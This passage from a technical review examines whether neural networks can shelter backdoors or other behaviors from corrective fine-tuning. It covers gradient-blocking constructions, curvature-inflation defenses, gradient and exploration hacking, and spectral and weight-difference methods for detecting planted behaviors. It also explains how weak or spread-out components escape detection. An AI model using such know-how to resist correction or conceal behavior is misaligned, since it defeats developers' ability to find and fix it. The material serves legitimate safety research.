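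In the proof, the new network contains three copies of the old one and outputs their majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. The voting unit also tolerates a small change to any one of its own weights. A gradient lists the effects of changing each weight alone, so every entry is zero. The theorem covers every loss computed from the network's outputs. It does not cover weight decay, which depends on the weights directly.

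Gradient descent could not have trained this network. The output of a threshold network jumps between 0 and 1 as its weights change and stays constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even without the copies. A developer would also notice the problem at once, because fine-tuning would have no effect.

Another of their constructions adds a cryptographic check alongside the original classifier. The check takes over the output only when the input contains a valid digital signature. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce such an input, so the client's fine-tuning data will not contain one. On all other inputs the check outputs a negative value, and if a threshold unit or a ReLU (which turns negative values into zero) follows it, the weights inside the check receive no gradient. The trigger weight in the linear model was protected in the same way, but this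 construction also guarantees that the client cannot find the trigger by chance. Because the check reads the input directly, changes to the rest of the classifier do not affect it either.

The client could still find this check by examining the weights. For a simpler network, with one layer of random features, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights, including spectral tests, can detect if certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They left open whether that backdoor can survive gradient descent. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version but does not test its persistence. Goldwasser and colleagues' argument for persistence and their proof of concealment from weight inspection therefore apply to different backdoors.

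*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to block gradients from harmful examples in language models. The method inserts a fixed module after the last transformer layer, with a matrix $W$ chosen so that $hW = 0$ for the internal states $h$ that a set of harmful examples produces. Every term of the module's derivative contains $hW$ or $hW^{\top}$, so no gradient from these examples reaches the layers below. In six combinations of model and dataset, the success rate of harmful requests after malicious fine-tuning stayed close to its level before release.

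The module's output also contains the factor $hW$, so blocking the gradient exactly would also erase the signal. Huang and colleagues instead approximate the condition with a threshold and a gate on the backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients. They also assume that the user cannot remove or retrain the module, but a developer correcting their own model could do both.

### Shelter through sharpness

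In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make some directions so sharp that training can take only tiny steps in any direction. This is nearly the opposite of hiding a behavior in flat directions.

A model with three weights shows the principle. Its output is $ab\,x_1 + c\,x_2$, where each feature is independently +1 or −1, and $a$ and $b$ both start at 1. Near a perfect fit, the largest curvature involving $a$ and $b$ is $a^2 + b^2 = 2$, and the curvature along $c$ is 1. With a step size of 0.5, an error in $c$ halves at every step. Changing $a$ to 1,000 and $b$ to 0.001 keeps their product at 1, so every output stays the same, but it raises the largest curvature to about a million. Training then diverges at any step size above 0.000002, and at 0.000001 an error in $c$ takes about 693,000 steps to halve.

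The change shelters whatever depends on the other directions. It doesn't protect the sharp direction itself, because at that step size gradient descent corrects a small error along it almost immediately.

Rosati and colleagues extend this to deep networks by relating the weight spectrum to the Hessian. Take the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights of two different layers. In standard architectures, some of these blocks of the Hessian are a product $A W C$, where $W$ is the weight matrix of another layer and $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the rest of the network. The theorem then gives

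$$\sigma_1(H) \;\geq\; \sigma_r(A)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma_s(C)\,\cos\theta_1 \cos\theta_2$$

for any $r$ and $s$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $\sigma_r$ the $r$-th largest. For the Hessian, $\sigma_1$ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The angles measure how well the matrices line up. If neither cosine is close to zero, a very large singular value in $W$ forces a very large curvature somewhere in the network. The bound says little if the matrices line up badly, in which case one may have to inflate more layers or more singular values.

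Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a factor $\alpha$ and inserts an extra layer after each to cancel the change. Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, scores on five standard benchmarks moved by at most one point. The aim is to push the largest workable learning rate below the smallest one that has any effect, which they put at around $10^{-6}$ for many language models. Adam's separate scaling for each weight does not solve the problem, because the inflated layer multiplies the effect of any change to the layer that cancels it.

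In one experiment, the researchers tried to reteach hazardous biology to a Llama-3.1-8B model that had undergone unlearning of it. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60 percent on a test of that knowledge after an average of 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, every run at every learning rate diverged, usually within about ten steps, and accuracy stayed near 20 percent. Ten earlier defenses failed once the researchers varied the learning rate. Optimizers that take curvature into account did not overcome SpecDef at high multipliers, although Muon, the most successful of them, did not reliably diverge until $\alpha$ reached 100,000.

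Smaller multipliers could instead speed up training. When the experimenters trained Llama on harmful answers at the lowest learning rate, the unmodified model took 293 steps to reach the target score. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, the model took 33 steps on average and its average final score was above the target, though at least one run diverged. A million was the only multiplier at which every run diverged.

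Rosati and colleagues count divergence as successful resistance, which makes sense if the purpose is to stop misuse. But divergence is weaker evidence that a behavior can survive correction unnoticed. A developer whose model collapsed after ten steps would go back to the earlier version and look for the cause. The weight spectrum would show it, because a few singular values would be thousands of times larger than before. The method also blocks all training, good or bad, rather than protecting one specific behavior.

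It is also easy to undo, because anyone who spots the extra layers can multiply each into its neighbor and recover the original matrix. Rosati and colleagues proved a more general limit that does not depend on spotting them. Under standard assumptions about bounded data and well-behaved activations, only the weight matrices can make curvature arbitrarily large without changing the function. If the largest singular value in an $n$-layer network is $M$, adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$, while model size grows only linearly with $k$. With $k = 3$, for example, a defender's multiplier of a million becomes three factors of 100.

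They tested this on Llama with a single inflated layer. The table shows accuracy on the biology test after retraining, with 60 percent as the target.

| Layers added | $\alpha = 10^5$ | $\alpha = 10^6$ | $\alpha = 10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 15% | 18% |
| 1 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| 2 | 61% | 60% | 17% |
| 3 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

In each column, learning failed while the remaining factor was 1,000 or more and returned once it fell to a few hundred. Undoing the change in every layer required a larger network. For a model with 360 million weights, the already enlarged network had to grow about fourfold at $\alpha = 10^5$ and tenfold at $10^7$.

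*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, proves that networks with identical outputs can respond differently to the same gradient step, so testing a model's answers cannot reveal this kind of difference.

### Whether training finds extreme weights

In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient descent could find weights like these if the loss rewarded them. They trained a two-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits to keep its outputs while increasing either its curvature or its distance from the original weights. They tried three learning rates and 29 trade-offs between the two aims. No run substantially raised curvature or distance while keeping the outputs, even though enlarging one layer and shrinking the other does both. The network was tiny and they clipped its gradients,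 so the result may not carry over to larger models. But if gradient descent doesn't find such weights when the loss rewards them, it probably won't find them without that reward.

Theory gives a reason to expect this. The rescaled model above has one very large factor next to one very small one. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that, in models built from products of matrices, continuous gradient descent preserves the imbalance between neighboring factors, so a network that starts balanced stays balanced. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, any imbalance shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $t$ is again the learning rate times the number of steps.

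The imbalance would fall by only about 0.1 percent over the 2,500-step safety training run considered earlier. Decay can therefore keep an imbalance from building up over a long pretraining run, but it will not remove one that somebody adds just before fine-tuning.

The random choice of examples in each batch also favors balance. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) finds that, even without weight decay, this randomness drives a network towards a state in which gradient noise is balanced between layers. *Learning the identity* (2026) derives a related condition, under which neighboring layers have equal average squared gradients. The rescaled model is far from meeting this condition, because the gradient for $b$ is a million times the gradient for $a$.

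Ordinary training can still make a network more sensitive to changes in its weights. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) proves, for a two-layer linear model with small starting weights, that random weight changes do more damage the longer pretraining has gone on. But this sensitivity makes existing behavior easier to destroy, so it doesn't shelter a behavior that depends on the sensitive weights.

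### Gradient hacking

These results concern weights that gradient descent might reach by accident. In *Gradient hacking*, a 2019 forum post, Evan Hubinger raised the possibility that a network could steer its own training. He imagined a network capable enough to pursue its own goal and understand how training works. It might check whether its goal was intact and perform very badly if it wasn't. Changing the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would avoid changing it.

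The main difficulty with this proposal is how suddenly the failure sets in. Suppose the network works normally until its goal has changed by some threshold amount, and then fails. Before the threshold, the gradient contains no sign of the failure, so training can keep changing the goal until it crosses the threshold. If performance instead falls gradually as the goal changes, the loss has a slope, but training can reduce the loss by weakening the check as well as by restoring the goal. Richard Ngo, in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, agrees that repeated failure would create pressure against either the commitment to fail or the ability to notice changes, but adds that both might be hard to train out of an intelligent and determined agent.

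Conjecture's 2023 essay makes the strongest general case against gradient hacking. If a subnetwork makes the output worse, training changes its internal weights, its inputs, its outputs and the parts of the network that respond to it in the same step. A tripwire would not protect the subnetwork, because gradient descent would set it off and then remove it. Conjecture allows for exceptions, including clipped gradients, errors that cancel within a batch, and parts of the architecture that block gradients, but argues that developers could see most of these without understanding the network in detail. The argument covers only supervised training on a fixed distribution of data.

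Attempts to build a gradient hacker by hand have gone badly. Leo Gao's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarizes a long discussion among researchers who tried. Their design needed a stored goal that training could not alter and a mechanism that penalized the network for departing from it. They considered four ways to protect a component:

- **Fixed architecture.** A component with no trainable weights is safe, but the design then depends on features that most architectures lack.
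- **Blocked gradients.** A function shaped like a staircase with small steps passes information forward and has zero slope almost everywhere. Gao doubted that a network would learn one or keep it stable.
- **Dependence.** If another useful part of the network relies on the component, training should restore it after any harmful change. But training may also move the component to suit the part that relies on it.
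- **Multiplication by zero.** This removes the gradient completely, and also any effect the component could have during training.

The group produced neither a working example nor a proof that one is impossible. In the comments, one reader suggested redundancy, the idea Goldwasser and colleagues used. Gao replied with a short proof that if two copies of a component receive no gradient when they agree, they cannot influence the output while they agree. Let $C(f_1, f_2)$ combine the outputs of the two copies. For neither copy to receive a gradient when they agree, both partial derivatives of $C$ must be zero whenever $f_1 = f_2$. The function $g(x) = C(x, x)$ then has zero slope everywhere, so it is constant.

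This proof does not apply to the majority vote, because the vote's output jumps. Nor does it apply to a continuous function that is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in between, provided the copies output only values near 0 or 1. The proof therefore rules out protecting every possible output of a component, but not protecting a yes-or-no signal.

A commenter on Hubinger's post had tried something closer to the shelter hypothesis. He trained a digit classifier to mistake one digit for another, such as a 3 for an 8, and to have zero gradient on both digits. When he then fine-tuned it on correctly labeled digits, the mistake disappeared. This is a weak negative result, since he said he had not tried very hard to make it work, but the corrective data did contain the inputs that triggered the mistake.

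### Behavior that the training data never activate

Conjecture's argument does not cover a subnetwork that has no effect on the training loss. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature check is an extreme example of such a subnetwork, and a unit that responds only to a rare phrase is a more ordinary one.

Gao's objection to multiplication by zero likewise applies to gradient hacking but not to shelter, because a gradient hacker has to influence training while it is under way. A sheltered backdoor has to stay inactive during corrective fine-tuning and work afterwards, and a gate that stays closed until the trigger appears allows both. The network doesn't need to understand training or have goals for this to happen.

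More recent work on gradient hacking leaves this possibility open. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* considers whether a model hiding a dangerous ability could resist supervised fine-tuning on correct answers. Its evidence comes from tamper-resistance methods such as TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights to withstand them, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo the protection. Researchers using TAR control the weights, the data and the optimizer, whereas a model could act only through its own outputs and internal states, so the post concludes that gradient hacking would be harder still. It acknowledges that tamper-resistance methods may not be very good yet.

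That argument assumes the fine-tuning questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, so the behavior being corrected is active throughout fine-tuning. A commenter on the post points out that this doesn't hold for backdoors, since removing one may require training on inputs that contain the trigger.

Under reinforcement learning, a model can avoid correction in another way. It learns from answers it generates itself, so training can't reinforce a behavior the model never tries. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and *Exploration Hacking*, a 2026 conference presentation, investigates whether language models can learn to resist training this way. Exploration hacking works through the training data, so it doesn't need special weight directions.

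Ordinary training could build a shelter unaided if it first taught the model a behavior in some unusual context and later corrected the model on data that never included that context. Backdoor experiments arrange this sequence deliberately, but it could also occur by accident because pretraining text covers far more situations than any safety dataset. The gate would still have to stay closed as the layers that feed it change, and the behavior would have to depend mainly on weights that ordinary inputs do not use.

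## What the spectra of trained weight matrices show

Before training, a network's weight matrices contain random numbers. Random matrix theory predicts the singular values and singular vectors of such matrices very accurately, so where a trained matrix departs from the prediction, training has probably added structure. This comparison is appealing as a way to look for hidden behavior because it requires no data and no guess about the trigger. However, it can miss a learned component that is too weak to show up in the spectrum but still controls the output on some inputs.

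### What a random matrix looks like

Take a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is the smaller number, and fill it with independent random entries of mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values fall between two sharp edges:

$$\nu_{\pm} = \sigma\left(\sqrt{n} \pm \sqrt{m}\right)$$

Between the edges, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives their density:

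$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{\pi \sigma^2 m\, \nu}\sqrt{(\nu_+^2 - \nu^2)(\nu^2 - \nu_-^2)}$$

For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, the square roots of the dimensions are 32 and 64, so the random bulk of singular values runs from 0.02 × (64 − 32) = 0.64 to 0.02 × (64 + 32) = 1.92. In a trained matrix with the same dimensions and standard deviation, singular values of 0.3 and 2.5 would both be outliers.

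Researchers usually have to estimate $\sigma$ from the trained matrix, and outliers inflate the estimate. Martin and Mahoney suggest shuffling the entries as a check. Shuffling keeps the weights' values but destroys their arrangement, so the shuffled matrix's spectrum approximates the spectrum expected if the same values were arranged at random.

A second test uses the singular vectors. In a random matrix, the entries of a singular vector with $m$ entries behave like draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$, which physicists call the Porter–Thomas distribution. For 1,024 entries, the standard deviation is about 0.031. A trained vector's entries can be compared with that Gaussian using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A vector concentrated on a few entries fails this test. Even a random vector is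 somewhat uneven. The fourth powers of its entries add up to about $3/m$, so its participation ratio is about 341 out of 1,024. A vector counts as localized only if its ratio is well below that.

A weight matrix can pass both tests and still contain learned information. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) gives an example in which one network learns to imitate another whose weights are random. A perfect imitator with the same architecture also has weights that look random, although it learned all of them.

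### The detection threshold

Suppose training adds a single component $\beta\, u v^{\top}$ to the random matrix, where $u$ and $v$ have length one and $\beta$ is the component's strength. The component produces an outlier only if its strength exceeds

$$\beta_c = \sigma\,(mn)^{1/4}$$

Mathematicians call this the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. Above the threshold, the largest singular value is about

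$$\nu_{\max} = \frac{\sqrt{(\beta^2 + \sigma^2 m)(\beta^2 + \sigma^2 n)}}{\beta}$$

For the 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the threshold is about 0.905. The table also shows the overlap between the top singular vector and the true $u$, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap comes from a formula that *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment* (Gupta, 2026) applies to fine-tuning.

| Strength of the added component | Largest singular value | Overlap with the true direction |
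|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.92 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.93 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 | 1.99 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 2.14 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 2.49 | 0.87 |
| 3.0 | 3.34 | 0.95 |

The largest singular value of a purely random matrix of this size varies by about 0.005 between draws, so even a component of strength 1.0 would be hard to notice.

A component of strength 0.9 leaves no outlier, and if it is spread evenly, it changes each entry by only about 2 percent of the typical entry size. It can still have a large effect. The random part of the matrix turns a typical input of length 1 into an output of length about 0.64. If the input points along $v$, the component adds 0.9 along $u$, more than the rest of the matrix contributes. A trigger that pushed a layer's input towards $v$ could therefore cause a strong response that does not show up in the spectrum.

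Spreading a change over several directions also hides it. A component of strength 1.5 puts the largest singular value at 2.14, but four components of strength 0.75 have the same total squared size and produce no outlier. Gupta uses this difference to propose a test for misaligned fine-tuning. The test would work if misaligned fine-tuning concentrated its changes in a few directions while harmless fine-tuning of the same size spread them widely, which Gupta assumes but has not measured.

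### Why differences are easier to inspect

The threshold is proportional to $\sigma$, so removing random variation from the matrix makes weaker components visible. Subtracting an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, does this. Suppose fine-tuning adds a component of strength 0.5 to the same matrix and shifts every entry by a random amount with standard deviation 0.001. In the fine-tuned matrix, the component is well below the threshold of 0.905. In the difference between the two checkpoints, the bulk runs from 0.032 to 0.096 and the threshold is about 0.045, so the component appears as a singular value of about 0.505, about five times the upper edge of the bulk.

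Thamm and colleagues found a case in which a layer had learned something although its weights still looked random. They trained a small image classifier while keeping its weights close to their starting values. It reached 50.4 percent accuracy, compared with 55.2 percent under normal training, and its weight matrices still looked random. Resetting the second hidden layer to its starting values lowered accuracy to 42.3 percent, which showed that the layer had learned something. When they subtracted the starting weights, the singular vectors with the largest singular values no longer fitted the Porter–Thomas distribution.

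To subtract earlier weights from the current ones, a developer needs a checkpoint from before the model learned the behavior. Meeting this requirement is easy for a backdoor added during fine-tuning, if the developer has the original model. If the model learned the behavior during pretraining, the difference from a suitable checkpoint may also contain many changes from ordinary learning.

### Heavy tails in image classifiers

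Martin and Mahoney's simple model of a random bulk with a few outliers fits some older networks. They retrained LeNet5, a 1990s design for recognizing handwritten digits, and examined the squared singular values of its main dense layer. On their scale, most of these followed the Marchenko–Pastur law up to about 3.5, and a few outliers reached about 25. In larger networks such as AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, the bulk had no clear upper edge and faded into a long tail. Martin and Mahoney described this tail with a power law, in which the density at squared singular value $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ was between 2 and 4 in more than 80 percent of about a hundred layers from image and language models.

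If the tail is heavy in this sense, no particular size separates learned structure from noise, and the number of outliers depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. The shape of the spectrum also depends on training settings. When Martin and Mahoney reduced the batch size from 500 to 2, the spectrum of a small version of AlexNet changed from nearly random to heavy-tailed, and the network's accuracy on new images improved. In ten training runs of this network, the singular vectors belonging to outliers were more localized than those in the bulk, clearly in one layer and less so in another. This is evidence that some learned directions concentrate on fewer neurons than chance would produce.

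Thamm and colleagues dispute Martin and Mahoney's power law, although both groups fitted the same exponent, 2.29, to the first dense layer of AlexNet. Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with other curves, such as the exponential and the log-normal, and selected the best fit. The best of several curves can still fit poorly, so Thamm and colleagues also tested whether the power law fitted well in absolute terms. They rejected it in six of eight layers, including that AlexNet layer.

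The two groups agree that the largest singular values carry learned structure. Thamm and colleagues found that most other singular vectors in their image classifiers were indistinguishable from random ones, and that the gaps between neighboring singular values also matched the prediction for random matrices. They infer that most of each matrix contains no relevant information. That inference is plausible for the image-classification tasks they studied, but the detection threshold and their own imitator example show that a weak or well-disguised component could go undetected.

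### Language models use both ends of the spectrum

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, studied the language models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which usually widens its input with an up-projection matrix and then narrows it with a down-projection. The query matrices, which help decide where attention goes, had many large outliers in their spectra. The matrices that write attention's results back into the model were much closer to random.

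One way to check whether outliers reflect learning is to compare each matrix's singular vectors with the main patterns of variation in its inputs, computed on ordinary text. In BERT's tenth layer, some singular vectors of the up-projection had an overlap above 0.5 with one of these patterns, whereas chance would give a little over 0.1 in 768 dimensions. The overlap was high for singular values above and below the random bulk, and considerably lower for those within it.

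A small singular value can carry information because a random rectangular matrix has none near zero. In the 1,024 by 4,096 example, no random singular value is below 0.64, so if training reduces one to 0.3, it has made the matrix suppress a direction that it would otherwise pass on. Staats and colleagues tested whether small singular values matter by setting a different tenth of Pythia's singular values to zero each time and measuring perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. In BERT, the small values became more important after fine-tuning on a task.

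The two kinds of outlier also appeared at different times. In the tenth layer of Pythia, the directions with the largest singular values lined up with patterns in the signals within the first 1,000 training updates. The directions with the smallest singular values in the down-projection did so only late in pretraining. A search that keeps only the largest singular values would miss this later learning.

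The random-looking bulk can also contain information that affects the network's output, as the threshold calculation predicts. In a separate experiment, Staats and colleagues removed the smallest 20 percent of singular values from two image classifiers. This had a negligible effect on the normally trained classifier but significantly reduced the accuracy of the other, whose weights had stayed near their random starting values.

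### Spectral traps

In *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) used the spectra of weight matrices to look for overfitting in small networks trained far longer than usual. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but starts to do well on new ones only much later. When training continued after that, accuracy on new examples fell again while accuracy on the training examples stayed nearly perfect, a phase they call anti-grokking.

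Correlation traps are outliers that remain in a weight matrix's spectrum after its entries are shuffled. In one study, the first layer of a digit classifier had none before grokking, none at peak accuracy and nine after accuracy on new digits had collapsed. Two small transformers followed a similar pattern. Weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the loss of accuracy.

Because shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights, a trap can depend only on which values the matrix contains. A few very large weights would be enough to produce one. In a 200 by 200 layer, according to the threshold formula, any single weight more than about 14 times the typical size produces an outlier. The controls mostly fit this explanation. Subtracting each layer's average weight reduced the total number of traps only from 38 to 36, while setting an equal number of the largest weights to zero reduced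 it to 23. Traps are therefore probably a sign of localization in individual weights, and a behavior spread over many ordinary-sized weights would not produce one.

To test a trap's effect, Prakash and Martin removed it from the shuffled matrix, put the entries back in their original order and tested the network. Some removals improved accuracy on new examples, some reduced it and some had no noticeable effect. Removing traps while training continued raised accuracy from 50.3 to 64.5 percent. Editing the largest weights instead raised it to 58.9 percent, and training without either change left it at 50.8 percent. The damage persisted through ordinary training, as a sheltered behavior would, but the network already classified the training examples almost perfectly. The experiment didn't test whether training on examples chosen to correct the mistakes would have repaired the damage.

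Prakash and Martin also found many traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. They present these counts as exploratory and did not test how the traps affect the models' behavior. Because traps had mixed effects in the small networks, the counts alone are not evidence that either model contains anything harmful.

### Finding planted behaviors in weight differences

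The best spectral evidence about unwanted behavior comes from comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) computed the difference in weights for two matrices in every layer and kept the top 20 singular vectors of each difference. They monitored how closely the model's activations aligned with these vectors and flagged any input whose alignment fell outside the range seen so far. Across nine sets of backdoored models, which complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present, the monitor caught 93 to 100 percent of triggered cases and flagged fewer than 1 percent of harmless inputs.

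When Zhong and Raghunathan skipped the subtraction and used the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was unreliable, ranging from perfect for some models to nearly random for others. A prominent direction is not suspicious in itself, because the same method picked out harmless specialties in ordinary commercial models, such as solving math problems and writing prompts for an image generator.

They also examined models that had undergone unlearning, a form of corrective fine-tuning. They steered one model's activations using the top directions of the weight change, which partly restored the dangerous knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. The model had evidently retained some of that knowledge, which is consistent with shelter but also with correction that suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

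A monitor of this kind flags a behavior only when someone uses the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried to identify the behavior in advance by translating the top singular vectors into words. They scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary by how much each vector would promote it, after correcting for the average effect of the later layers. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top. Their best method put a token naming the planted behavior among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, all using one four-billion-weight model. Half the settings used backdoors trained to leave the model's behavior on ordinary inputs unchanged. Methods that compared outputs or internal signals on ordinary text did much worse on these, while the weight-based method was mostly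 unaffected.

As a control, they trained other models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A related method, which ranks tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them, ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. The trace therefore showed that fine-tuning had taught the model to recognize the phrase, but not whether the phrase triggered any behavior.

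The top singular vectors can also miss much of the change that fine-tuning makes. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned copies of a small code-writing model, some with a backdoor that redirected web requests to a different host. In three of these models, the top 16 singular vectors held only 15 to 19 percent of the squared change in a typical layer's feed-forward output matrix. The top directions showed the complete backdoor rule, both the original ending of the host name and its replacement, in 10 of 17 backdoored models.

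Bulut therefore added a direct calculation of how the last layer's output had changed, and gave a one-page summary to a language model to review. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of 48 backdoored models trained with LoRA, although LoRA changes each matrix in only a few singular directions. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor did detect LoRA backdoors, so the failure probably came from how the summary described the directions.

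*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) scores each token by how strongly the weight change in early layers acts on it, without relying on top singular vectors. The raw scores were almost useless, since even two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Both had amplified directions that were already prominent in the original model. After Khilar compared each score with those from several clean fine-tunes, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

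Khilar then restored every scanned weight to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. The behavior could therefore do without the weights that revealed the trigger, so a developer who erased that visible trace would have left the backdoor almost intact.

### Whether gradients reach the visible directions

These results support the first link in the shelter hypothesis, that trained networks contain localized directions. The weight differences add that planted behaviors can leave traces in a few singular directions, but they do not show that corrective gradients would miss those directions. A short calculation explains why the spectrum cannot settle that question. Suppose a layer receives input $x_i$ on corrective example $i$, and let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output. Over $N$ examples, the slope of the corrective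 loss with respect to the singular value $\sigma_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_c}{\partial \sigma_k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (u_k \cdot \delta_i)(v_k \cdot x_i)$$

The right-hand side does not contain $\sigma_k$. The slope depends on whether the corrective inputs have a component along $v_k$ and whether changing the output along $u_k$ would reduce the loss. A large outlier could receive a strong gradient from one set of examples and none from another.

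The overlaps measured by Staats and colleagues suggest that many outliers are poor places to shelter a behavior. The outliers' singular vectors line up with patterns in the signals that ordinary text produces, so ordinary corrective examples may well have components along them. The size of those components depends on how much the signals vary along each pattern, which the overlap does not measure. A direction that responds only to a rare trigger would be unlikely to line up with these patterns, and it would leave no outlier if its component in the weight matrix were below the detection threshold. To find out whether training can reach such a direction, one would have to measure gradients or loss curvature on the corrective examples.

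## What loss curvature shows about the directions training uses

Flat directions are the obvious place to look for sheltered behaviors, because the loss has almost no slope there for training to follow. In experiments, most of the progress in training comes from outside the sharpest directions, so training does not just move the weights along a few sharp directions and leave the flat ones alone. But in one small network, training left the weights almost unchanged along thousands of directions, and moving the weights along those directions altered the network's predictions on unusual inputs.

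### The spectrum and how to estimate it

In a classifier, the Hessian typically has about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes. The rest cluster near zero, and some are negative, which means the loss curves downward in the corresponding directions. Researchers can compute all the eigenvalues only for small networks. The Hessian of a model with 168 million weights has about 28 quadrillion entries and would fill more than 100 petabytes.

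Multiplying the Hessian by a single vector $v$ is much cheaper, because the product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$:

$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

The Lanczos method starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, removes the part of the result that lies along earlier vectors, and repeats. After $m$ rounds it produces an $m \times m$ matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian. The method estimates the largest eigenvalues individually, but deeper in the spectrum each estimate represents a large group of eigenvalues.

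In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 rounds on a language model with 168 million weights. Storing the vectors took about 750 gigabytes, and the estimates reached eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. In models trained with small and medium batches, the spectrum split near rank 8,192, the vocabulary size. This fits the pattern in classifiers, since a language model's classes are the tokens it can predict.

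Below the split, the eigenvalues declined smoothly. The Gauss–Newton matrix approximates the Hessian by treating the network's outputs as linear in its weights. Its eigenvalue at rank $i$ was roughly proportional to $1/i$, so the millionth eigenvalue was about a tenth of the hundred-thousandth. The full Hessian's eigenvalues declined more slowly, roughly as $i^{-0.65}$. Flatness in this tail is a matter of degree, with no boundary in the spectrum between nearly flat and exactly flat directions.

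### Gradients that point along sharp directions

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies in the sharpest directions. For a task with $k$ classes, let $g_{\text{top}}$ be the part of the gradient $g$ inside the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors. Their measure is

$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{top}} \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

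In three image classifiers, including ResNet-18, this fraction started small and rose close to 1 early in training. For a random direction in a ten-class network with 100,000 weights, the fraction would be about 0.0001.

Gur-Ari and colleagues also used a test that takes less compute, the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $Hg$. It is close to zero for a random direction in the full weight space, and they estimated about 0.87 for a random direction within the sharp subspace. Across nine settings, including training with Adam and training on random labels, the average cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. The sharp subspace also changed little after about the first hundred steps, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated within it. The subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept changing. They suggested that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly evolving subspace, which would leave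 almost all of weight space available as shelter.

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, offer an explanation for the alignment. A classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. They found that the gradient of any one class's score points in a similar direction for different inputs. If $c_k$ is that shared direction for class $k$, the gradient of the loss is roughly

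$$g \approx \sum_k a_k\, c_k$$

where $a_k$ is the average gap between the predicted probability of class $k$ and the right answer. The main part of the Hessian consists of products of the same vectors $c_k$, so the gradient and the sharp directions occupy the same small space. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the gaps $a_k$ add up to 0, which removes one dimension. This agrees with a detail in the measurements of Gur-Ari and colleagues. With ten classes, the stable subspace seemed to have nine dimensions.

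### Training in one subspace at a time

A large gradient along the sharp directions does not prove that moving along them lowers the loss. To test whether it does, experimenters split each update into its sharp part and the remainder, then apply only one part. In these experiments, "flat" means everything outside the sharpest few directions, so flat-only training can still use directions with moderate curvature.

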